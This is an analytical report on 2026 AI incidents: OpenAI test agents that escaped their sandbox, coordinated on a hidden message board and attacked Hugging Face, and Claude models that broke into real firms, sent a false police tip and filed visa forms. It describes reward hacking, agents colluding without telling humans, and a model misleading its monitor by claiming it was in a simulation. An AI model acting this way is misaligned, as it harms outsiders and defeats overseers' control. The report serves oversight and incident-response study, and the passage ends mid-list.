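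OpenAI has published only part of one row, the total of over 200 referrals. Its first Community Safety Report is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026, with updates every six months. The company has promised anonymised examples and relevant data but has not said which figures it will include.

OpenAI already publishes more about other subjects. Its *Trust & transparency* page counts 126,597 reports of child sexual exploitation and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026, but not the company's own referrals to the police. In November OpenAI also released test results for a new detector of child abuse images. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* reports that the detector flagged 48% fewer images while finding the same number of abusive ones.

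Showing the same for threats of violence would be harder. A reviewer can look at an image and decide whether it is abusive, but if the police visit a user and no attack follows, nobody can be sure the visit prevented one. Misses are easier to count, because each known attacker's account can be traced back through the chain. The Southport Inquiry examined a list of more than 30 mass-casualty cases in which attackers had allegedly used AI. For each case, the company could report whether its systems had flagged the account, who had reviewed it and why the warning had gone no further.

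## The warnings before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, 2026

OpenAI has published much of this information about another danger it missed. In July 2026, while the company was testing how well its AI agents could hack, several hundred of them joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August 2026, describes what staff had noticed beforehand. The first sign came more than six weeks before the break-in.

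In the test, ExploitGym, each agent must break into a program through one particular flaw. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access, to contain them. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. Agents stuck on the unsolved tasks looked for ways to cheat. They used a shared service that supplied software packages as a message board and as a route to the internet.

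About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

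### What staff saw and what they decided

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at OpenAI | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent used the message board, and agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team, which OpenAI does not name | OpenAI mentions none |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the research network; responders traced this to an ExploitGym run and found the message board | Responders and on-call staff | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
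| 4–5 July | The package service failed under heavy use by agents; responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it | Incident responders | They took the service offline on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 6 July | A rebuilt service came online with the known flaw blocked | Leaders of incident response, who were unaware of the message board | OpenAI reported the flaw to the service's developer |
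| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed | Whoever approved the restart | To continue testing |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again, set up a new board and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | Nobody, by OpenAI's account | None |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Staff who dealt with Hugging Face as a supplier | They asked whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
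| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Incident responders | They began stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym |

The attack on Hugging Face set off none of OpenAI's alarms. The alert of 19 July, six days after the attack ended, concerned a separate break-in by agents to OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI connected the two only when it and Hugging Face compared stolen credentials. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server, so they might have traced the attack to OpenAI themselves. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because it never alerted the researchers running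 the test.

The response on 19 July was also slow. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had sent the alert.

### An observation without an owner

Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that one team at OpenAI knew in late May that the company's models were reaching the open internet. OpenAI has not said whether that team told anyone else.

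OpenAI's partial explanation is that agents' behaviour does not always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents. The agents had built the message board with credentials that OpenAI gave them for installing software, so a security engineer who heard only about the board might not have considered it a break-in. A safety team that mainly watched for harm to users would have found none, because the agents were still in training.

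The team also had to pick out serious warnings from many routine ones. Models in training often find unintended ways to earn a high score, which researchers call reward hacking, and OpenAI patches most of the cases it finds. A researcher who regularly sees agents cheat may come to see one more trick as normal, much as NASA's engineers came to see O-ring erosion as normal. But unauthorised internet access was more serious than an ordinary trick, because OpenAI was relying on the sandbox to test models safely with their safeguards off.

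Delay made this danger worse because OpenAI trained the research model while the board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind that model and found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for things to exploit, and that some had earned rewards for doing so. If OpenAI had acted in May, it could have closed the route and avoided training the model to look for other routes.

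### The alert of 27 June

The tool's June alert flagged real misbehaviour. Responders traced it to the right test and discovered the message board, but on-call staff then let the run continue.

OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. Staff may have given it because they expected agents in a hacking test to scan networks. If agents scan in nearly every such run, whether or not they have escaped, scanning has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is weak evidence of an escape. But the responders also knew that the agents were using a shared service to communicate and to move through the network, neither of which was part of the test. If an attack on an outside company is 1,000 times as bad as losing a day of testing, a one-day pause that would prevent it is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 0.1%.

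Staff apparently did not know that agents had gained administrator-level control of the package service the day before. The agents kept that control for another week, until they overloaded the service and it failed. An outage is hard to ignore because it stops other people's work, but agents can misuse a working service for days without inconveniencing anyone.

Stopping the run may also have been difficult. Responders started shutting down ExploitGym on 19 July but did not fully block new runs until the next day. They had no tool to halt tests of a given type across the company, though OpenAI is now building one.

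However, a pause in June would not necessarily have prevented the attack. OpenAI paused its hacking tests after the outage, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from new runs that it launched from 7 July onwards. A longer pause would have helped only if someone had used it to work out what the agents were doing.

### Three reports about one service

By 6 July three groups of staff had seen agents misuse the same package service: the team in May, the responders on 27 June and the responders after the outage. Responders had described the message board nine days earlier, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that it existed or why it mattered. At Pearl Harbor the two warnings had gone to different armed services, whereas these three groups were all in the same company.

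Reading the reports together would have changed the diagnosis. Taken alone, the July evidence pointed to a software flaw, and OpenAI responded sensibly to that. It blocked the flaw, removed the shared credentials from new runs and rebuilt the service, which also erased the old message board, according to METR. The May and June reports pointed to a tendency in the agents themselves, which would remain after any repair to the software.

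Suppose, for illustration, that on 6 July the leaders thought there was a 10% chance that agents would find another way to do the same thing. Suppose also that each earlier sighting was five times as likely if the agents had a general tendency to do this as if the July break-in was an isolated case. The June report would have raised the 10% to 36%, and adding the May report would have raised it to 74%. The true figures would be somewhat lower because both sightings involved the same service, so they were not fully independent.

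The repair worked for less than two days. The first of the runs METR studied began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and agents reached the internet just after midnight. By the following afternoon, the agents had a new message board, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them.

Leaders who had seen all three reports might still have restarted the tests, perhaps with tighter controls. OpenAI concedes only that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (also quoted in Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*).

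### Whether a monitor would have caught it

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. But the company used them mainly on models helping its staff write code, not on research work such as these tests. It has since extended them. OpenAI claims that if its current system had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

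A monitor could plausibly have given more than a day's warning. In OpenAI's log, agents first wrote to the new message board at 16:01 UTC on 8 July, and a Hugging Face server first disclosed internal data to them about 60 hours later, so the monitor would have needed to notice something within the first 36 hours. On what became the main board, METR counted 53 agents posting within three hours of the first message, and they reasoned openly about it. One wrote, "We've found other agents!" If a monitor had only a 5% chance of catching each of those 53, and the chances were independent, it would have had a 93% chance of catching at least one. The real figure would be lower because copies of the same model reason alike, but the monitor would also have had many more hours and many more agents to work with.

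This does not show how well the system would catch the next incident. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after learning what the agents had done, and it acknowledges that hindsight has made it better at finding this kind of behaviour in old records. A system that developers improved by studying one attack should do well when tested on that attack. The company also gives no false-alarm rate. Its review of past records covered millions of runs, so even a low rate could mean many false alarms.

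Later events give some reason for doubt. In September, OpenAI disclosed that new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet, and that a review had found other unauthorised access that nobody had detected (DT Next). Some of that access may have happened before the new monitors were in place.

Paging the security team would also have achieved little if staff had responded as they did on 27 June. OpenAI addresses this with a new rule for the most severe alerts. The company expects the staff it pages to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. People who want to continue must therefore show that it is safe, whereas the engineers at Thiokol had to prove that launching was dangerous. The rule would have meant a pause after the June alert, which responders had confirmed. But OpenAI describes it as a rule for chain-of-thought monitors,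 and the June alert came from a network security tool. Staff could also still dismiss an alert as normal behaviour for a hacking test.

### The employees' emails

Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, a New York Times investigation by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman. According to the full story in DT Next, executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed.

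OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company was committed to safety and took all security concerns seriously. He said OpenAI had internal channels for reporting safety issues, had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" in improving its security practices.

The reporters saw the messages but have not published them in full, and the statement that nothing changed comes from anonymous employees. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright. Executives at a large company probably receive many requests for more security, and journalists look for the ones that later proved right. Still, the emails identified a gap that OpenAI has since admitted. In this account, the executives answered that the schedule mattered more, not that the monitoring was good enough.

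Even on those terms, not adding monitors in the spring looks like a poor decision in hindsight. After the attack, OpenAI disabled ExploitGym and stopped all work on the research model, and in September it paused training of its most advanced models. Adding monitors would probably have delayed its work less than these stoppages did, although nobody can be sure that they would have prevented the attack.

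In the remarks quoted, Pusateri did not explain how the internal channels work, who reads the reports or what happens if a manager disagrees. The two employees had gone directly to executives, who had the most authority to act but also the most reason to protect the release date. OpenAI had no known equivalent of Martha's Rule that would have let them ask a separate team for a review. Employees also told the Times that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, and that managers had dismissed the concerns or acted too slowly.

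Outsiders who reported security flaws had similar trouble. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security non-profit, reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats. He said his report languished in OpenAI's official programme until he contacted friends at the company. When researchers at the firm Hacktron showed they could break into OpenAI's systems, the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. These cases concern ordinary software security, so they are only indirect evidence of how OpenAI treats warnings about its agents.

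### The Davis-Besse memos

A warning can get lost even when its author has identified the danger exactly. The Kemeny Commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1979) describes a September 1977 incident at Davis-Besse, an Ohio nuclear plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A gauge misleadingly showed the water level rising, so the operators interfered with the emergency cooling. The reactor was at only 9% power, and the incident did no serious harm.

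Two Babcock & Wilcox engineers, Joseph Kelly and Bert Dunn, feared that operators elsewhere would make the same mistake. Kelly wrote a memo on 1 November 1977, according to Dunn's deposition in the files of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. The exhibits from the Kemeny Commission's hearings include two memos by Dunn. One internal memo warned that damage to the reactor's fuel would have been "quite possible, perhaps probable" at full power.

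No warning reached the plants. An engineer at another utility wrote to Babcock & Wilcox about the same problem in April 1978 and waited nine months for a reply. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the reactor core was badly damaged. The Kemeny Commission found that a senior engineer's warning 13 months earlier, which could have prevented the accident, had fallen "between the cracks". It also found that the plant's management had no group responsible for receiving and acting on employees' safety concerns.

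### Agents that could have raised the alarm

The agents knew about the attack long before OpenAI did. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. In its roughly 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered telling a human about the hacking or cheating, and none of them tried to.

The few agents that considered telling a human gave practical reasons for not doing so. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. One agent that found leaked Hugging Face credentials considered notifying someone but noted that it had no user to tell. Another called for urgent containment after finding a private key, but sent the message to the other agents.

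If the 1,200 agents had each had an independent 1% chance of alerting a human, the chance that none would was about 1 in 170,000. But nearly all were copies of one model, so they tended to make the same choice, like Sah and Stiglitz's reviewers when they all reason the same way, and having more agents added little protection.

A reporting channel for agents might help. In one case, an agent asked the board for permission to email a researcher about access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as manipulative, and the first accepted the veto. So at least some agents would object to misconduct when asked. OpenAI's plans cover warnings from automated monitors and employees, but do not mention warnings from agents.

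METR's investigators had unusual access, but they did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, so they could not check its account of the earlier warnings or its claim about the monitor. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all of the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI's response to the incident and its planned fixes were outside their remit.

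The investigators also could not question the research model, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. METR says these cuts left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and the count of three to six comes from this kind of automated search. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits. It admits that while drafting the report it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, but it stands by its findings.

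### The promised response process

OpenAI plans to add to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan a protocol for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that goes against its developers' intentions. The plan has a remedy for each of the four failures, but many details are still missing.

| Failure | Promised change | Not yet public |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody took charge of the May observation | A procedure for assessing what employees and monitors notice, with named teams that must take part | Which teams, and how an employee starts the process |
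| Nobody joined the three reports | A central process with clear ownership of safety, security and alignment concerns | Whether anyone will compare each new report with earlier ones |
| The June alert did not stop the run | Severity levels with a set response for each, and clear authority to pause work and approve a restart | The levels, and who holds that authority |
| No monitor read the agents' reasoning | Monitors on all work in which a model has tools, with staff on call at all hours | Error rates, and how much work the monitors cover so far |

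The severity levels would be a form of graded escalation. OpenAI's examples of behaviour that may trigger them include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Staff saw both in May, so under such a rule the team would have had to report them even if it thought the agents were only cheating. The protocol will also specify who decides when to notify affected companies, which is separate from any legal duty to tell a government.

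Who can approve a restart may matter as much as who can order a pause. OpenAI resumed testing two days after finding that agents had taken over the package service, and it has not said who approved the restart or what they knew. It also has not said whether its Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee had heard about any of the warnings before 19 July. Both have since reviewed its fixes.

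Outside critics have mostly criticized other things. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents and is less technical than Hugging Face's account. METR fills part of that gap with its finding that the agents were told to use only the intended flaw and warned that other methods would fail. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, told the Times that the company had very bad security and sloppy training practices. If he is right, faster escalation would limit the damage from such incidents but would not make them less frequent.

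Investigators with legal powers may learn more about who told whom. Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and that other states' attorneys general have asked it to preserve internal documents. OpenAI has been searching records of past training and test runs for similar behaviour, and its disclosure prompted Anthropic to do the same with its own tests.

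## Anthropic's late discoveries in its own test records, 2026

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. By the next day it had found that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations, the first in April. The evidence was in the transcripts, which record what a model reasons and does at each step, but neither Anthropic nor its testing partner had noticed it. Later searches revealed a fourth break-in and a false tip about a murder that a model had sent to Philadelphia police.

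### The break-ins

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the tests as exercises in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt told Claude it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the tests.

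Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and accessed several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security firm's database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it concluded the company was real.

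This first search covered 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet. In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR noticed a set the search had missed. The set included a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had attacked outside systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

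### The false tip and the visa forms

The tip came from an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One of the pages was on a police website about unsolved murders. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" and asked the police to get in touch. It left the name and contact fields blank, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

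*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that another model had sent 20 visa applications to the State Department through its public website. Nineteen dated from August, after Anthropic had found the first break-ins.

| Event | Happened | Anthropic found it | What Anthropic did | Told those affected | Their response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
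| Three break-ins | From April | 24 July | Stopped all hacking tests on 23 July | 27 July | The two organisations it could reach had noticed nothing |
| Fourth break-in | January | August | Widened the search | By 9 September | – |
| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | Reported that the activity had ended | 8 October | The State Department said it had processed none of them |
| False tip | 18 July | 28 September | Ended the test and added a check to future ones | 7 October | Police found the tip marked as spam and called the delay "unacceptable" |

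The dates for the tip come from a police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them where to look.

### Why a sample misses rare events

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran. For the rest, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains, it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A sample is a good way to measure something common and a poor way to find something rare. If one transcript in 100,000 shows a dangerous behaviour, the chance that a random sample of n transcripts includes at least one is

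1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

This chance is about 1% for 1,000 transcripts and reaches 95% at about 300,000. Reading that many at ten minutes each would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 years for one full-time employee.

A clean sample can also leave many bad runs undetected. If reviewers read 1,000 random transcripts and find no bad runs, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000, which would still allow about 420 bad runs among 141,006.

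The three incidents in Anthropic's first search spanned six runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 4% chance of including any of the six. Reviewers would have had to read 39% of the runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six, and about 97% for the same chance of finding all three incidents, since two of the incidents happened in a single run each.

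Some behaviours are rarer still. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the original document on Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports clearly dishonest behaviour in under 0.0002% of monitored responses. At a rate of one in 500,000, Anthropic would need to monitor about 1.5 million responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

Anthropic missed the January break-in for a different reason. It had wrongly assumed that the 141,006 runs were all the runs with possible internet access, and the break-in happened in a run outside that set.

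### From the archive to the review queue

An automated monitor can read every transcript, but even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose a company has 10 million transcripts, of which 100 show the dangerous behaviour, and a monitor flags 90% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 90 real cases and about 100,000 false ones. If a second monitor with the same error rates checks the flagged transcripts, and its mistakes are independent of the first's, 81 real cases and about 1,000 false ones remain.

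| What people read | Share that is real | Chance that 1,000 include a real case | Number needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random transcripts | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 300,000 |
| Transcripts that one monitor flagged | 1 in 1,100 | 59% | 3,300 |
| Transcripts that both monitors flagged | 1 in 13 | Almost 100% | 40 |

Finding one case is much easier than finding them all. With a single monitor, people would have to read all 100,000 flagged transcripts to find the 90 real cases. The second monitor makes the queue manageable but misses nine more real cases.

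Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed these in the second stage, because reading them at ten minutes each would take one person about 850 years. Anthropic's summary of the search gives no figure for how many transcripts people then read. Anthropic's conclusion that there were no other serious cases therefore depends heavily on Claude's judgement. The search found the four known break-ins again, which offers some reassurance, but its designers already knew what those looked like.

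A model can also mislead its monitor. Anthropic tried its newer monitors on the three break-ins from the July report. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but a set that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 break-in, the one that worried Anthropic most. Mythos 5 had kept writing that it was in a simulation, and these monitors treated this claim as true.

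That transcript contained plain evidence that the system was real. Anthropic showed each piece of output from the run, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said the system was real for only 1% of its actions. A monitor that saw the outputs without the model's commentary might therefore have done better, but it would have missed anything the commentary revealed about the model's intentions.

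### Searching for what is hardly ever there

Anthropic runs monitors on its training tasks to find ones that reward a model for cheating. By the spring of 2026, faulty tasks were arriving faster than staff could filter or fix them, and a person had to decide what to do with each flagged task. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in training for longer.

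Anthropic does not explain why the reviewers did this. One possibility is the low-prevalence effect, which psychologists have studied mainly in people searching images. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* reports that the volunteers found about 93% of targets when half of the images contained one, but about 70% when only 1% did.

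Part of the change is a stricter threshold for reporting a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which both hits and false alarms fell as targets became rarer, and people were quicker to answer that nothing was there. Under the likelihood-ratio rule, a searcher should demand evidence 99 times as strong when the base rate drops from 50% to 1%, so becoming stricter is not in itself a mistake. But searchers also looked at fewer objects in each image, so they gathered less evidence.

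Later studies found the effect in trained radiologists and American airport screeners, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was easy.

Most remedies have had disappointing results. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven, including slower responses and pairs of searchers, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one helped: inserting bursts of images in which targets were common and telling people how they had done. It also increased false alarms, so it may have worked mainly by loosening the threshold again. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test images with known targets did not improve sensitivity over having each image screened twice.

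If reviewers missed 30% of the 90 real cases in the first monitor's queue, they would overlook 27, compared with about 6 at the lower miss rate. The comparison is loose, since reading a long transcript differs from scanning a picture of a suitcase. Still, a company could easily copy the one remedy that worked by mixing bursts of known bad transcripts into the queue and telling reviewers which ones they had missed. The extra false alarms would require only a second reading, a much smaller burden than recalling a healthy woman for a biopsy.

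### The training that Anthropic reversed

In February 2026, Anthropic caught a problem early while training Claude Mythos Preview. Staff noticed the model adding notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version of the model from before it learned these habits, and changed the tasks that had taught them.

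This warning was easier to catch than the break-ins. A habit that turns up in one transcript in 100 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a random sample of 300. Anthropic does not say how common these habits were, but they appeared across different kinds of task. The company was also watching its training tasks closely, after failing to notice until late in training that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was prone to cheating. It admits that its monitoring overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms.

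The decision was also comparatively easy because only three days of training were at stake, nobody outside the company was involved, and waiting could have made the habits harder to remove. In April Anthropic took a more disruptive step. It froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems during that time. Neither step was enough. Mythos 5, which uploaded the malicious package, was the most willing of the models Anthropic later tested to attack outsiders or leave its sandbox, and the company suspects that flaws remaining in its training contributed to the incidents.

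### Disclosure and delay

The public might never have heard of these incidents without Anthropic's own reports. The two hacked organisations it reached had noticed nothing, and the tip was in a spam folder. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day it saw the first suspicious transcripts. It told the affected organisations three days after identifying the break-ins, with a weekend in between.

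In July, Anthropic had called the break-ins closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment, because Claude had apparently believed that the targets were simulated. It publicly withdrew that judgement in September, after replaying the Mythos 5 transcript with altered evidence at the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. Stronger signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without them. It did abandon the original route when a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet. The first diagnosis resulted from publishing within a week. The mistake mattered because a company that blames a badly configured test will repair the test and leave the model alone.

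The criticism of the delay is strongest for the period before Anthropic discovered the tip. The police learned of the tip 81 days after Claude sent it, and Anthropic itself did not know about it for the first 72. Meeting the White House's demand that companies disclose incidents immediately would have removed only the other nine days. Those nine days are still hard to excuse, since Anthropic had completed the same step in three days in July and telephoning the police takes little effort.

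Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip and the other cases in the report as having had "minimal real-world impact". That is true, but the Philadelphia tip had minimal impact because of a spam filter. If a detective had spent a week on it, Anthropic's transcript would have looked the same and taken just as long to find.

Public anger about the delay could also discourage other companies from searching their old transcripts. A developer that never searches has nothing to disclose, just as Edmondson's worst-led hospital units recorded few errors. An expert interviewed by Reuters, cited in Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, suspects that leading AI companies have had other undetected or undisclosed incidents.

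METR has agreed to investigate the four break-ins for an initial eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins. If METR searches those transcripts using its own methods, any further break-ins it finds would give a first outside estimate of how many Anthropic's search missed.

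## Rules on when AI incidents must be reported to governments

Anthropic reported its models' break-ins voluntarily. California's law on reporting AI incidents had been in force since January 2026, but it probably did not cover them, because nobody died or was hurt and the models had apparently not deceived Anthropic to escape its controls. Each such law sets how serious an event must be, and how sure the company must be that it happened, before the company has to report it to the government.

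### The laws in California, New York and the European Union

California's law is *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53. It applies to developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and requires them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury.
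- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines this as a single incident, such as a cyberattack by an unsupervised model, that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

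New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original 2025 bill also covered incidents that merely showed an increased risk of critical harm, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The final version uses California's four categories instead. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents". A voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines for these reports.

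| Rule | What counts | Must harm have occurred? | Evidence needed | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The four kinds of incident above | Yes, except for deception | The company has discovered an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority for imminent risks |
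| RAISE Act | The same | Yes, except for deception | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent risks | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services; police or another suitable authority for imminent risks |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Yes, though a breach of rights need not injure anyone | Not specified | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
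| EU code of practice | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights | Yes, except for cybersecurity breaches | A reasonable likelihood that the model was responsible | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | The same |

New York's legislators won the shorter deadline and the "reasonable belief" test in negotiations with Hochul, who had proposed California's terms (Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025)). The test lets a company report an incident before it is certain, but does not widen what counts as an incident. A company that reasonably believes an agent escaped and harmed nobody still does not have to report it, unless the agent also deceived the company in the way the fourth category describes.

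California and New York can each fine a company up to $1 million for failing to report, and New York can fine up to $3 million for later violations. The fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller developers of such models have the same duty to report. Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests but will produce annual anonymised summaries, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York.

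The deadlines start when the company learns of an incident, so even if Anthropic's January break-in had counted, a report filed days after its discovery in August would have been on time. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that these laws and a similar one in Illinois do not specify how a company must investigate an incident or what evidence it must keep. If a company deleted its transcripts every month, it would discover fewer incidents.

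### The federal demand of October 2026

On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force demanded that all AI companies "immediately disclose incidents involving their models". ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) Their statement, which Curi and colleagues reproduce, calls disclosure "not optional" and a national security obligation. But it cites no statute, sets no penalty and does not define an incident.

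The only basis it mentions is a memorandum of understanding with AI companies. This appears to be the accord described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a single page of voluntary commitments to safety controls and audits that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting and that one of its leaders still had to build the reporting system.

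The demand therefore has the lowest threshold and the weakest legal force of any of these rules. Companies that want the government's goodwill may comply anyway, but each must decide what counts as an incident. A proper federal rule could change much more, because California and New York can both let developers follow federal reporting requirements instead of state ones if the federal requirements are at least as strict.

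### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether criteria like these would catch real incidents. They were interested in when an AI incident needs an international response, which is a narrower question than when a company should tell its own government. From AI laws, incident databases and older reporting systems in fields such as health, finance and aviation, they collected 27 possible considerations and reduced them to eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

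1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does an existing exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's weights leak, or did the developer lose control? If so, escalate at once, without waiting for harm.
4. Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it on a scale of 1 to 5?
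6. Does containing it require several countries to coordinate?
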